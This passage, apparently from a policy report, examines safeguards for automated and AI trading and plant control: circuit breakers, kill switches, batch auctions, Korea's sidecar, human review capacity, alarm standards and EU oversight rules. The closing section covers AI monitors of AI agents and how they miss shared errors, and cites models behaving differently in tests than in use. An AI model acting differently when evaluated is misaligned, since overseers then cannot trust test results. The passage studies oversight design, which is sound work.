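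The magnet effect also appears in theory. In *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, Chen, Petukhov, Wang and Xing model a market in which everyone knows the threshold. In their model, the circuit breaker makes prices more volatile as they approach the threshold, which makes a halt more likely.

In the US, by contrast, a study by WFE, the exchanges' trade association, found that traders tended to hold back from aggressive orders just before the halts of March 2020. The working group likewise saw no magnet effect at 7% or 13%, though the index never reached 13%. In 2016 an advisory committee to the SEC had cited the Chinese evidence when it suggested raising the first US threshold to 10%, but the SEC kept it at 7%. The index had fallen 7% on only 16 days since 1962, so most investors rarely need to think about the threshold, while those in a market like South Korea's in 2026 have had much more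 reason to.

### Kill switches

A kill switch stops one firm, whereas a price halt stops everyone, including firms whose programs work correctly. Regulation 2017/589 requires algorithmic traders in the EU to be able to immediately cancel any or all of their unfilled orders on every exchange they use. They must also be able to tell which algorithm, trader or client each order belongs to, which Knight's staff could not do quickly. EU exchanges must have their own kill switch too, for example in case a member's systems are too badly broken to cancel orders. The US market access rule requires limits but doesn't specifically mention a kill switch, though many exchanges offer one.

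An exchange's kill switch has the advantage of being separate from the firm's software, because a switch inside a faulty trading system may fail along with it. Chemical plants keep their safety systems separate from the ordinary controls for the same reason.

The switch doesn't undo trades. If the firm in the earlier example stops its program after five minutes, it still owns $60 million of shares, and a 2% fall in the market costs it another $1.2 million. Stopping can also create risk. Suppose a market maker has bought $10 million of shares and is selling futures to protect against a fall. If someone presses the switch when it has sold only $4 million, the other $6 million is unprotected. Staff who aren't sure there is a fault therefore have a reason to hesitate. Linking the switch to an exposure limit removes the hesitation, but a wrong measurement can then stop a program that is working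 properly in the middle of a hedge.

### Slowing the loop itself

Limits, halts and kill switches act after something has gone wrong. Some economists would rather change how everyday trading works, so that being a few millionths of a second faster is no longer profitable.

#### Frequent batch auctions

Budish, Cramton and Shim, whose theory lies behind the London study of trading races, proposed that exchanges collect orders for a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, and then match them all at a single price, instead of matching them one at a time. In continuous trading, a firm that sees news 10 millionths of a second before its rival wins the race every time. With an auction every tenth of a second, its lead matters only if the news arrives in the last 10 millionths of a second before an auction, which happens one time in 10,000. Otherwise both firms' orders reach the same auction,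 and the one with the better price wins.

Auctions could also make feedback loops more stable. A program that acts every millisecond on prices ten milliseconds old has a delay of ten steps. In the simple model used for the reactor, its gain must stay below 0.15. If the market holds an auction every 100 milliseconds, the program sees the latest price before it places its next order, so the delay falls to zero steps and the limit on its gain rises to 2. But each auction gathers 100 milliseconds of orders, which may raise the combined gain of all the programs, so auctions don't guarantee stability.

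A tenth of a second is too short for a person to step in, and auctions would have made no difference to a fault like Knight Capital's.

A large market can run on auctions, as Taiwan's stock exchange did by matching orders every few seconds until it changed to continuous trading in March 2020. In Europe, Cboe runs auctions lasting up to a tenth of a second alongside its continuous market. No large share market appears to have replaced continuous trading with frequent auctions, so the estimated saving from ending London's trading races remains untested.

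An exchange that switched to periodic auctions alone might lose business to rivals that trade continuously. Its prices would also be slightly out of date between auctions, and trading programs could still race to trade on the difference elsewhere. Investors who need to buy one asset and sell another at the same moment would be less sure of completing both trades. In rarely traded shares, many auctions would have no buyer or no seller.

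#### Speed bumps

A speed bump is a short, deliberate delay. The US exchange IEX sends incoming orders through a coil of fibre-optic cable, which delays them by 350 millionths of a second. If a delay is the same for every message, the fastest firm still arrives first, but IEX's delay helps because it lets the exchange update the prices of some waiting orders before a fast trader reaches them.

Other exchanges delay only traders who want to accept a waiting offer, which gives market makers time to cancel. Toronto's Alpha exchange introduced a delay of one to three milliseconds in 2015. Chen, Foley, Goldstein and Ruf found in *The Value of a Millisecond* that fast market makers on Alpha benefited while trading became more expensive in the wider market. An offer is worth less to investors if its owner can withdraw it when someone tries to accept it. In 2020 the SEC rejected a similar plan from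 Cboe because the exchange had not shown that the plan would avoid unfair discrimination between traders.

Speed bumps also add delay to every feedback loop that passes through them, which reduces how fast a program can safely make corrections. A delay of a third of a millisecond hardly matters to a program that adjusts its orders once a second, but it could make one that reacts in microseconds less stable, even if the speed bump makes trading fairer.

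### A market-wide stop for faulty AI models

These safeguards work the same way whether or not an AI model placed the order. In the speech *Agents of change*, Bank of England deputy governor Breeden (2026) raised the possibility of safeguards that could restrict or halt trading across a whole market if faulty AI models caused a crash. This was a question for the Bank's simulation work with the BIS and the Bundesbank, not a proposed rule. Breeden also considered it unrealistic to rely on a person to approve everything an agent does.

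An ordinary circuit breaker already stops a deep fall, whatever the cause. A special stop for faulty programs would be useful only if it acted earlier or stopped only those programs. Either way, it would need to distinguish a faulty model from one reacting correctly to bad news. The two can look alike because both produce heavy selling by many firms at once.

A detector would also have to be extremely accurate. Suppose faulty models cause a serious fall once every five years, or about 1,250 trading days. A detector that catches 95% of such falls and raises a false alarm on only 1% of other days would halt trading wrongly about 12 times in that period and correctly about once. Officials could reduce false alarms by turning the detector on only after a 5% fall, but by then the market would be close to triggering the ordinary circuit breaker.

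Order records in the EU already include a code for the algorithm behind an order, but the code doesn't show which AI model the algorithm relies on or whether dozens of firms rent the same one. Regulators would need that information before a crisis.

#### South Korea's stop for trading programs

South Korea's *sidecar* rule comes close to a stop for automated traders. It suspends program trading for five minutes when futures on the country's main share index, the KOSPI 200, move at least 5% and stay there for a minute. Lee (2026) explains in *Korea's sidecar system faces test as triggers hit record high* that the rule blocks only program orders in the direction of the move. Private investors' ordinary orders and futures trading continue.

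The KOSPI market had 49 sidecars by late September 2026, compared with 26 in 2008, during the financial crisis. On 28 July the index opened 5.3% lower and a sidecar stopped program selling for five minutes, but prices kept falling and a full circuit breaker followed. The same thing happened the next day. Critics told Lee that investors may hurry to sell before a sidecar begins, and that orders build up during the pause and arrive together afterwards.

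This record shows that a market can keep falling while programs are stopped. It doesn't prove that sidecars are useless, because oil prices and fears about interest rates were driving the July falls, and nobody knows what would have happened without the suspensions. Im (2026), in *Do South Korea's sidecars still serve purpose?*, points out that the rule can't easily distinguish a real disruption from a temporary price adjustment or one large trade. A stop for AI models would have the same difficulty. The United States introduced its own sidecar in 1988 but abolished it in 1999, after the SEC found that halts could interfere with price discovery.

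#### What happens to liquidity and hedges

Stopping AI programs removes their buying as well as their selling. Suppose they account for half of the selling in a falling market and supply 60% of the offers to buy. If the price fall is proportional to the selling and inversely proportional to the offers available, then:

new price fall ÷ old price fall = (1 − 0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.6) = 1.25

The stop makes the fall 25% larger. If the programs did 80% of the selling, the stop would halve the fall. It therefore helps only if the programs do a larger share of the selling than of the buying. Officials would have to estimate both shares within minutes, while market makers were already withdrawing.

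Stops can also delay hedging. Dealers who have sold investors protection against a fall often need to sell more futures as the market drops. Suppose each of 50 dealers must sell another $5 million for every 1% the market falls. If a stop blocks their programs while the market falls 4%, each dealer will be $20 million behind on its hedging. When the stop ends, the dealers will together have $1 billion of futures to sell at once.

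The stop would also need to cover linked markets. *Market-wide circuit breakers*, a set of reform proposals from the trading firm Optiver, warns that uncoordinated halts outside normal US hours can cause prices to diverge between shares and futures that should move together. Optiver earns money by trading such assets against each other, so it has an interest in keeping all of them open, but its point is supported by the events of August 2015, when the prices of some funds diverged from the value of the shares they held. Stopping an AI model used in London, New York and Tokyo would require regulators in all three places to act together.

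Less restrictive versions might avoid some of this damage. After a sudden move in a major share, Hong Kong lets trading continue for five minutes within a fixed price range. Exchanges could also limit AI programs to orders that reduce their risk, so that dealers could complete their hedges. But an exchange usually sees only part of a firm's position, so it couldn't tell which orders reduce the firm's risk.

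Trading would be harder to restart after a halt caused by a faulty model than after an ordinary one. A 15-minute pause gives people time to read the news and reconsider their orders, but the model will still have the same fault when the pause ends. Someone would have to repair it, go back to an earlier version or keep it out of the market. If many firms rented the same model, they would all depend on one supplier to find the fault, and the market would be without their offers to buy and sell while they waited.

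## Designing work so that people can still intervene

A trading halt or a protection trip gives staff time to act, but whether they can use it depends on choices their employer made much earlier, such as how many systems each person watches, what the screens show and who may stop the equipment without asking permission.

### Approving, supervising and setting limits

A person can approve each action, which puts them in the loop, or supervise with the power to stop the system, which puts them on the loop. They can also set limits in advance and be out of the loop when the system acts. Each role requires time, information, skill and authority, but in different forms:

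| | Approving each action | Supervising with power to stop | Setting limits in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Enough to check each action before it is due | Enough to notice a problem, decide and stop the system before the harm is serious | Days or weeks, and again whenever conditions change |
| Information | What the action will do, and a separate way to check it | What the system is doing and how close it is to its limits | How the system behaves in rare conditions, and which other systems it affects |
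| Skill | Knowing the task well enough to spot a bad decision | Diagnosing faults and taking over | Foreseeing failures and testing for them |
| Authority | Refusing an action without a penalty for the delay | Stopping the system without asking first | Making limits binding on people who would profit from looser ones |

A person who lacks one of these can fail even with all the others. The operators at Milford Haven had nearly five hours and the power to shut the unit down, but didn't know that a valve was stuck. Knight's technicians could see that something was badly wrong, but had no clear guidance on when to disconnect the router.

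Operators who have formal authority to stop a unit may still be reluctant to use it. Suppose that stopping the unit costs $200,000 and an accident would cost $20 million. Stopping is worthwhile whenever the chance of an accident is above 1%. If operators stop the unit when the chance is just over 1%, about 99 of every 100 stops will turn out to have been unnecessary. A manager who criticises each of them will teach the operators to wait until the danger is obvious.

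UK regulators expect people in finance to move gradually from doing and approving tasks to setting limits. TLT's *FCA publishes landmark Mills Review into AI and retail financial services*, a law firm's summary, describes an "autonomy spectrum" along which people stop performing tasks and begin to set boundaries, grant permissions and oversee results. The FCA's *The Mills Review* adds that as firms delegate more, the main risk shifts from harm inside one firm to harm across the system. Limits are the only safeguard here that works at any speed, but a firm sets them for its own system and the failures it has thought of.

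### How many decisions one person can review

Suppose a manufacturer's AI agents place 600 orders an hour for parts and raw materials, and 1% of the orders are wrong. A person needs three minutes to check an order properly and has 45 minutes of each hour for checking, so they can check 15 orders an hour. Suppose they also recognise 80% of the wrong orders they check.

| Method | Reviewers | Orders checked an hour | Wrong orders caught, out of 6 |
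|---|---|---|---|
| Check everything | 40 | 600 | 4.8 |
| Check a random sample | 1 | 15 | 0.12 |
| Check 12 escalated orders and 3 random ones | 1 | 15 | 2.4 |

The last row requires a rule that picks out suspicious orders, such as unusually large ones or those from new suppliers. Its figures are based on the assumption that the rule finds half of the wrong orders and flags 1.5% of the correct ones, which comes to about 12 an hour. The reviewer then catches 20 times as many errors as with random checks alone, but more than half of the wrong orders still go through.

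The three random checks are meant to show when the escalation rule has stopped working. Over a 40-hour week they cover 120 orders that the rule let through, and the reviewer normally finds only one mistake every two weeks. If the agents start making a new kind of error that the rule misses, and 5% of the unflagged orders are wrong, the reviewer will find about five in a week.

One person can check at most 15 orders an hour, which is 2.5% of 600 orders or 1.25% of 1,200. If the firm doubles its agents' work and keeps the same escalation rule, 24 suspicious orders arrive each hour, and the reviewer either falls behind by nine an hour or spends less than two minutes on each. Rushed reviews are harder to notice than a backlog, because the records will show that a person approved everything.

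Delays build up even below that point. If 12 escalated orders an hour arrive at random and the reviewer can handle 15, the average time from escalation to answer is 1/(15 − 12) hours, or 20 minutes, by a standard queueing formula. That delay is acceptable for a steel order, but in a continuous control loop it would limit safe corrections to about 8% a minute.

A firm can't do this calculation without knowing how often its agents are wrong, and many firms don't track this closely. DIGIT reports that 94% of the firms that completed the UK survey in full had firm-wide AI policies, principles or standards, but only around half reported ongoing monitoring or periodic reviews of their systems.

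### Displays that show the limits

A supervisor needs to see how much the automation is correcting, as well as the results. In the earlier example of a clogging cooler, a temperature display alone shows nothing unusual on day 15. A valve display shows that the valve is 70% open and, at the present rate, will reach its limit in 15 days. The plant can then order a replacement cooler before there is an emergency.

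In a 2007 driving simulator study, Seppelt and Lee gave some drivers a display that continuously showed how well the adaptive cruise control was responding to the car ahead. When the situation exceeded the system's limits, those drivers braked faster and more consistently than drivers without the display.

A test with working plant operators supports this. Errington, Reising and colleagues (2005) compared two groups of operators from a Canadian chemical company handling simulated faults. One group used the plant's traditional screens, and the other used screens that gave an overview of the process and reserved bright colours for abnormal conditions. The second group resolved 96% of the faults, compared with 70% for the first, and took 41% less time. It also noticed 48% of the faults before the first alarm, compared with 10%. The difference is large, but the display may not explain all of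 it, because the groups came from different units and each was used to its own screens. Some of the researchers also worked for a consortium led by Honeywell, which sells such systems.

Learned controllers' decisions are harder to display because no small set of numbers explains them. CISA and ASD's ACSC encourage plants to use models that people can interpret where possible, but consider it an open question whether current tools for explaining AI decisions are good enough for industrial use. Even without explaining the model, a display can show which limits the controller is close to and what the previous control rule would have done.

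### Alarm standards

Two widely used documents set target rates for alarms: EEMUA 191, a guide from a British-based association of equipment users, and ISA-18.2, a US standard. Their main figures, for each operator, are roughly these:

| Measure | Target |
|---|---|
| Average rate in normal operation | 6 an hour is acceptable; 12 an hour is the most an operator can manage |
| Alarm flood | Begins at more than 10 alarms in 10 minutes |
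| Time spent in floods | Less than 1% |
| Priority of alarms | About 80% low, 15% medium and 5% high |

At the end, the two operators at Milford Haven were each receiving about 125 alarms per ten minutes, more than 12 times the rate at which a flood begins. The targets are far below the two alarms a minute that OE Digital gave as the most a person can sustain. An operator may be able to read and silence an alarm every 30 seconds, but six an hour leaves ten minutes to find the cause of each. The figures come mostly from surveys of plants and the judgement of experienced engineers, so meeting them does not guarantee that a plant's operators will cope.

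Engineers reach the targets mainly by deleting alarms that don't require anyone to act. They also change how the remaining ones work. If a tank's level hovers around an alarm limit of 80%, ripples on the surface can set off the alarm every minute. If the alarm resets only when the level falls below 77%, it sounds once. After a compressor trips, the system can hide the dozens of low-pressure alarms that result. Each of these filters can also hide a real fault. A filter at Citigroup removed 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders.

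AI fault detectors may add alarms faster than engineers remove them. CISA and ASD's ACSC advise plants to compare a detector's false alarms with how often real faults occur. Suppose a site has 1,000 pumps, two of which develop a fault in a typical month. A detector that finds 90% of faults and wrongly flags 2% of healthy pumps will produce about 22 alarms a month, of which two are real. The detector is probably worth using if each check takes an hour, but not if each alarm stops a pump automatically.

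### Regular practice

Operators can keep their skills by occasionally running the process by hand. If five crews at ENEOS each ran the butadiene column manually for one shift a month, five of about 90 monthly shifts would be manual, and the plant would give up less than 6% of the controller's savings. This practice is easy to cut from a budget because its cost is predictable and its benefit appears only in an emergency.

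Manual shifts in normal conditions don't teach operators to handle a failure. If a plant has five crews and needs an emergency takeover once every five years, each crew will face one every 25 years on average, and most operators will retire having dealt with one or none. A crew that rehearses a failure in a simulator every three months will practise about 100 times between real events. A company that trains its controller on a simulator, as ENEOS did, already has most of what it needs to train its operators.

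Experiments with airline pilots suggest what operators should practise. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) had 16 pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation switched off. Their instrument scanning and manual control were mostly intact, but they had more trouble recognising instrument failures and keeping track of the plane's position without a map display. Thinking through the flight may therefore need more practice than handling the controls. In an earlier experiment, Casner and colleagues found that pilots handled emergencies well when they were presented as in training, but less reliably when the same emergencies came as a surprise. Similarly, a plant crew that rehearses the same pump failure every quarter may mainly learn to recognise the exercise.

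### Handing over control

When automation switches off suddenly, the person takes over at the hardest moment, as drivers did in the motorway test when the cruise control cut out below 25 mph. In a 2014 driving-simulator study, Merat and colleagues found that drivers needed about 35 to 40 seconds after a handover to steer steadily again. They had their hands on the wheel long before that, so a system that checks only whether someone has taken the controls will hand over too early.

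A staged handover begins with a warning while the automation can still control the process. The system then shows what has changed and what it has already tried, and the operator takes over one control while the automation continues with the others. This works only if the system can detect that it is approaching its limits. It is easier to detect that a valve is nearly fully open than that a language model has misread a news story.

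The equipment also has to switch between manual and automatic control without a sudden change in output. The reactor controller described earlier needed an accumulated error of 60 degree-minutes to hold its cooling valve 30% open. Suppose an operator takes over at 30%, steadies the temperature and switches back to automatic. If the controller has reset its accumulated error to zero, it will immediately close the valve, and the reactor will heat up. Engineers prevent this with *bumpless transfer*, in which the controller sets its accumulated error to match the operator's valve position before it takes over.

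#### Falling back to manual

CISA and ASD's ACSC advise plants to set thresholds at which they abandon an AI system and return to conventional automation or manual control. Conventional automation is usually the better first choice, since it keeps running the loop while people investigate. Manual control also requires enough operators. If 10 loops each need a three-minute adjustment every 15 minutes, they require 120 minutes of work an hour, which is more than one operator can do. A plant that halved its crew after automating may no longer have enough operators to take over.

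Manual fallback works where people have maintained it. In December 2015, attackers used the control systems of three Ukrainian electricity distributors to cut off power to about 225,000 customers. Crews drove to the substations, closed the circuit breakers by hand and restored supply within about six hours. Although the cause was sabotage rather than a runaway loop, the case shows the value of keeping manual switches and staff who know where to find them.

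### Slowing down while a person decides

A firm can also design a system to slow down when something looks wrong. Slow selling helped Citigroup's trader, though only by accident. Suppose an agent buys $1 million of shares a minute and a monitor detects an unusual pattern. If a person takes ten minutes to decide what to do, the agent will buy another $10 million at full speed, but only $1 million at a tenth of that speed. If it was a false alarm, slowing down has delayed $9 million of purchases by about ten minutes, which usually costs the firm little.

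A process can be stopped completely only if it has a state in which it is safe to wait. Operators can often return a distillation column's product to the column and keep it running without output while they look for a fault. A market maker partway through a hedge has no such state, because its risk changes whenever prices move. Payment systems have the same problem on a larger scale. Some members of the Artificial Intelligence Consortium, a group of firms and experts that the Bank of England and the FCA convene, worried that a kill switch for one system could block payments throughout the financial system, according to the Bank's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) for February. Firms therefore need to choose and test a safe state for each process separately, and in some cases the safest option will be to run more slowly.

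### What authorities ask for

#### AI in industrial control

In December 2025, CISA, ASD's ACSC and agencies from five other countries published guidance on AI in industrial systems. Their clearest warning is that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in plants, because they can produce plausible but false information. The warning does not rule out using a language model to summarise maintenance records or propose a schedule, provided that it plays no part in deciding whether a reactor shuts down.

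When AI can change the control logic, the agencies recommend requiring a person to step in under set conditions, such as when a safety threshold is reached, a separate sensor gives a conflicting reading or the plant's state changes. They want operators to learn to check an AI system's output against other evidence, such as a voltage reading or the sound and feel of a machine. They also advise owners to test AI away from the live plant first, keep an inventory of every component that depends on AI, and negotiate with suppliers for the right to switch AI features off.

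This advice is sensible and addresses most of the failures described so far, but it is voluntary and sets no figures for alarm rates, practice hours or response times. A plant could therefore follow all of it and still give one operator too much to watch. Another gap, which the agencies acknowledge, is that existing technical standards for AI mostly concern office computing.

#### Article 14 of the EU's AI Act

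The EU has chosen binding rules for AI systems it classes as high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the people overseeing such a system must be able to disregard or reverse its output, and to halt it in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure. They must also be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly and stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to trust a machine's output too much, according to *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025). For some systems that identify people from their faces or other physical traits, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

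Companies don't have to comply with the high-risk rules yet. The rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). The EU postponed both dates in a 2026 amending law, partly because the technical standards were late. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one standard, on quality management.

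Annex III lists AI used as a safety component in the supply of electricity, gas or water. It doesn't list trading programs, so the EU's rules on algorithmic trading will continue to govern those in most cases.

Article 14 covers information and authority fairly well. It is weaker on time, since a stop button is little use to someone who would have to press it within a millisecond. Being aware of automation bias also helps little, because complacency affects even experts who know about it. An inspector can use a checklist to confirm that the button exists, but has to run a trial to learn whether anyone will press it in time. For example, the inspector can insert known errors into the work and count how many the supervisors catch. If they catch 80 out of 100, their true detection rate is probably between 72% and 88%.

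### Can a person approve everything an agent does?

On 30 June 2026, Breeden told a central bankers' forum that relying on a person in the loop for every action by agents that trade or make payments was unlikely to be realistic. She said financial rules were not written with autonomous agents in mind and may need more sophisticated arrangements for governance and accountability. In payments, it is still unclear how a customer can securely authorise an agent to carry out many transactions. A customer who asks an agent to keep the fridge full doesn't want to approve each purchase, so the practical choice is to limit how much the agent can spend and which suppliers it can use.

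The arithmetic supports Breeden, since one reviewer can handle 15 careful checks an hour and an execution algorithm may place more orders than that in a second. CISA and ASD's ACSC can reasonably ask for a person in the loop in a plant, where actions may be much less frequent. The ENEOS column needed adjusting four times an hour, so one person could easily approve every adjustment. Breeden was speaking of *all* actions, however. A firm can let an agent place small orders freely and still require approval before the agent opens an account with a new broker or exceeds a daily total.

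Financial firms had already told the Bank of England much the same at three roundtables in late 2025. According to the Bank's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026), participants said that the use of AI agents cast doubt on the idea of a human in the loop, and several wanted more emphasis on testing, monitoring and limits on outcomes. They no longer considered it workable to validate the most complex systems in the usual way, by understanding how inputs lead to outputs. These firms would save money if regulators stopped expecting human approval, so their view needs support from elsewhere, and the numbers provide much of it.

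The AI Consortium's members discussed the problem twice in 2026. In February they said keeping a person in the loop would become harder as firms moved agents from back-office work to dealing with markets. One member thought errors could become difficult to detect as firms used more AI, and that firms might have to monitor the individual parts of a system in real time instead of its outputs. Some asked whether any of this was new compared with algorithmic trading. Others answered that an AI model may respond differently to the same input, which makes past tests less informative.

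At a June meeting, members of the Bank of England's Artificial Intelligence Consortium observed that firms rely widely on human approval, although it isn't practical everywhere (*Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes*, 2026). They suggested *wargaming*, in which staff simulate a crisis to see how the system and the people around it respond. One of the consortium's working groups proposed that firms prepare for failures in four steps: identify the type of failure, decide which signals would reveal it, set the minimum evidence staff need to diagnose it, and choose in advance the control that would contain it.

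At Knight, the signal would have been more orders leaving the router than entering it, the evidence would have been a count of both, and the control would have been automatic disconnection. Like limits in general, the proposal is less useful for failures that nobody can describe beforehand. The minutes record members' personal views and do not indicate what the Bank or the FCA will require.

*Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reported in May that executives from the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, had suggested that accountability for the whole system mattered more than having a human in the loop. In *Rethinking regulation for the age of AI*, Rathi (2026), the FCA's chief executive, asked for both clear accountability and "the right human oversight", but did not specify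 what the right kind would be.

### Oversight in name only

A firm that can't review its agents' decisions may still be tempted to name a person as their overseer. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies and argues that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect of them, and that requiring oversight makes matters worse by giving false assurance. An agency can adopt a poor algorithm because a person is supposed to catch its mistakes, and the agency and the supplier can then blame that person for any mistakes that get through.

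Madeleine Elish argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that when an automated system fails, the nearest human operator may absorb the blame and so protect the technology and the company behind it. The title refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. One of her cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed in the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots misread the situation and lost control within minutes. Public accounts concentrated on the pilots' errors, although automation had left them with little practice in flying by hand at high altitude and they had to take over without a clear explanation.

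Some people who advise companies on the AI Act share this worry. An expert quoted in *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, complains that too many people treat human oversight as a cure-all and stop worrying about the AI once somebody is checking it.

Defenders of oversight can point out that people sometimes catch what machines miss, as when Citigroup's trader stopped a sale that automatic checks had left running. An oversight requirement also gives staff a legal basis to demand a stop button and the training to use it, which they might not get otherwise. Much of Green's criticism concerns rules that mention human review without saying what it involves, whereas the EU's law at least lists what the reviewer must be able to do.

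The evidence on blame is mixed. After the failures at Knight and Citigroup, regulators fined the firms and described in detail how poor controls and screens had contributed. Neither the FCA nor the PRA treated the typing error by Citigroup's trader as a sufficient explanation. But financial regulators have unusually good records and strong powers over firms, and an operator at a small factory may not get such a careful investigation.

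Green's proposal is a stronger answer than either keeping or dropping the requirement. An agency that wants to use an algorithm would first have to show why it is appropriate and produce evidence that people can oversee it as planned. The public could examine that case before the agency went ahead. Applied to a plant or a trading desk, this would mean testing supervisors with realistic faults before launch. If they caught too few, the company would have to slow the system, narrow its limits or leave it switched off. Such tests cost money, and the company would need to repeat them without warning, because supervisors who do well in a planned trial may still miss a fault on a quiet night two years later.

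Overall accountability can also exist in name only, since a senior manager who answers for 600 decisions an hour can't check them any more than a clerk can. But the manager can hire reviewers, replace a bad display or delay a launch, which a clerk usually has no power to do. Holding the manager responsible therefore places responsibility with someone who has the means to prevent failures.

### AI that supervises AI

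A second AI system could read all 600 of the manufacturer's orders each hour and pass the doubtful ones to a person. It would work at the agents' speed, without a person's lapses in attention. Suppose it catches 90% of wrong orders. If its mistakes are unrelated to the agents' mistakes, it will miss an average of 0.6 of the six wrong orders each hour. But if three of the six come from a false assumption that both systems share, perhaps because they were trained on the same text, the second system will miss all three. It will catch 90% of the rest, leaving an average of 3.3 wrong orders each hour, more than five times as many.

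Like a plant's safety system, a supervising AI should be as separate as possible from what it checks, with a different model, data and supplier. Complete independence is unlikely because so few companies build the leading models. Simple fixed checks, such as a limit on the total value of orders, also help because a model's misunderstanding can't affect them.

An AI supervisor that can stop or correct the agents is itself a controller, with its own gain and delay. If it reacts too strongly to old information, it can make the agents' behaviour swing. Agents may also change their behaviour in response to the supervisor, and Breeden cites evidence that some models behave differently in tests than in real use. AI supervision can greatly reduce what people must read, but a person still has to check how much the supervisor misses. Random checks and deliberately planted errors are again the most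 practical tools for this.
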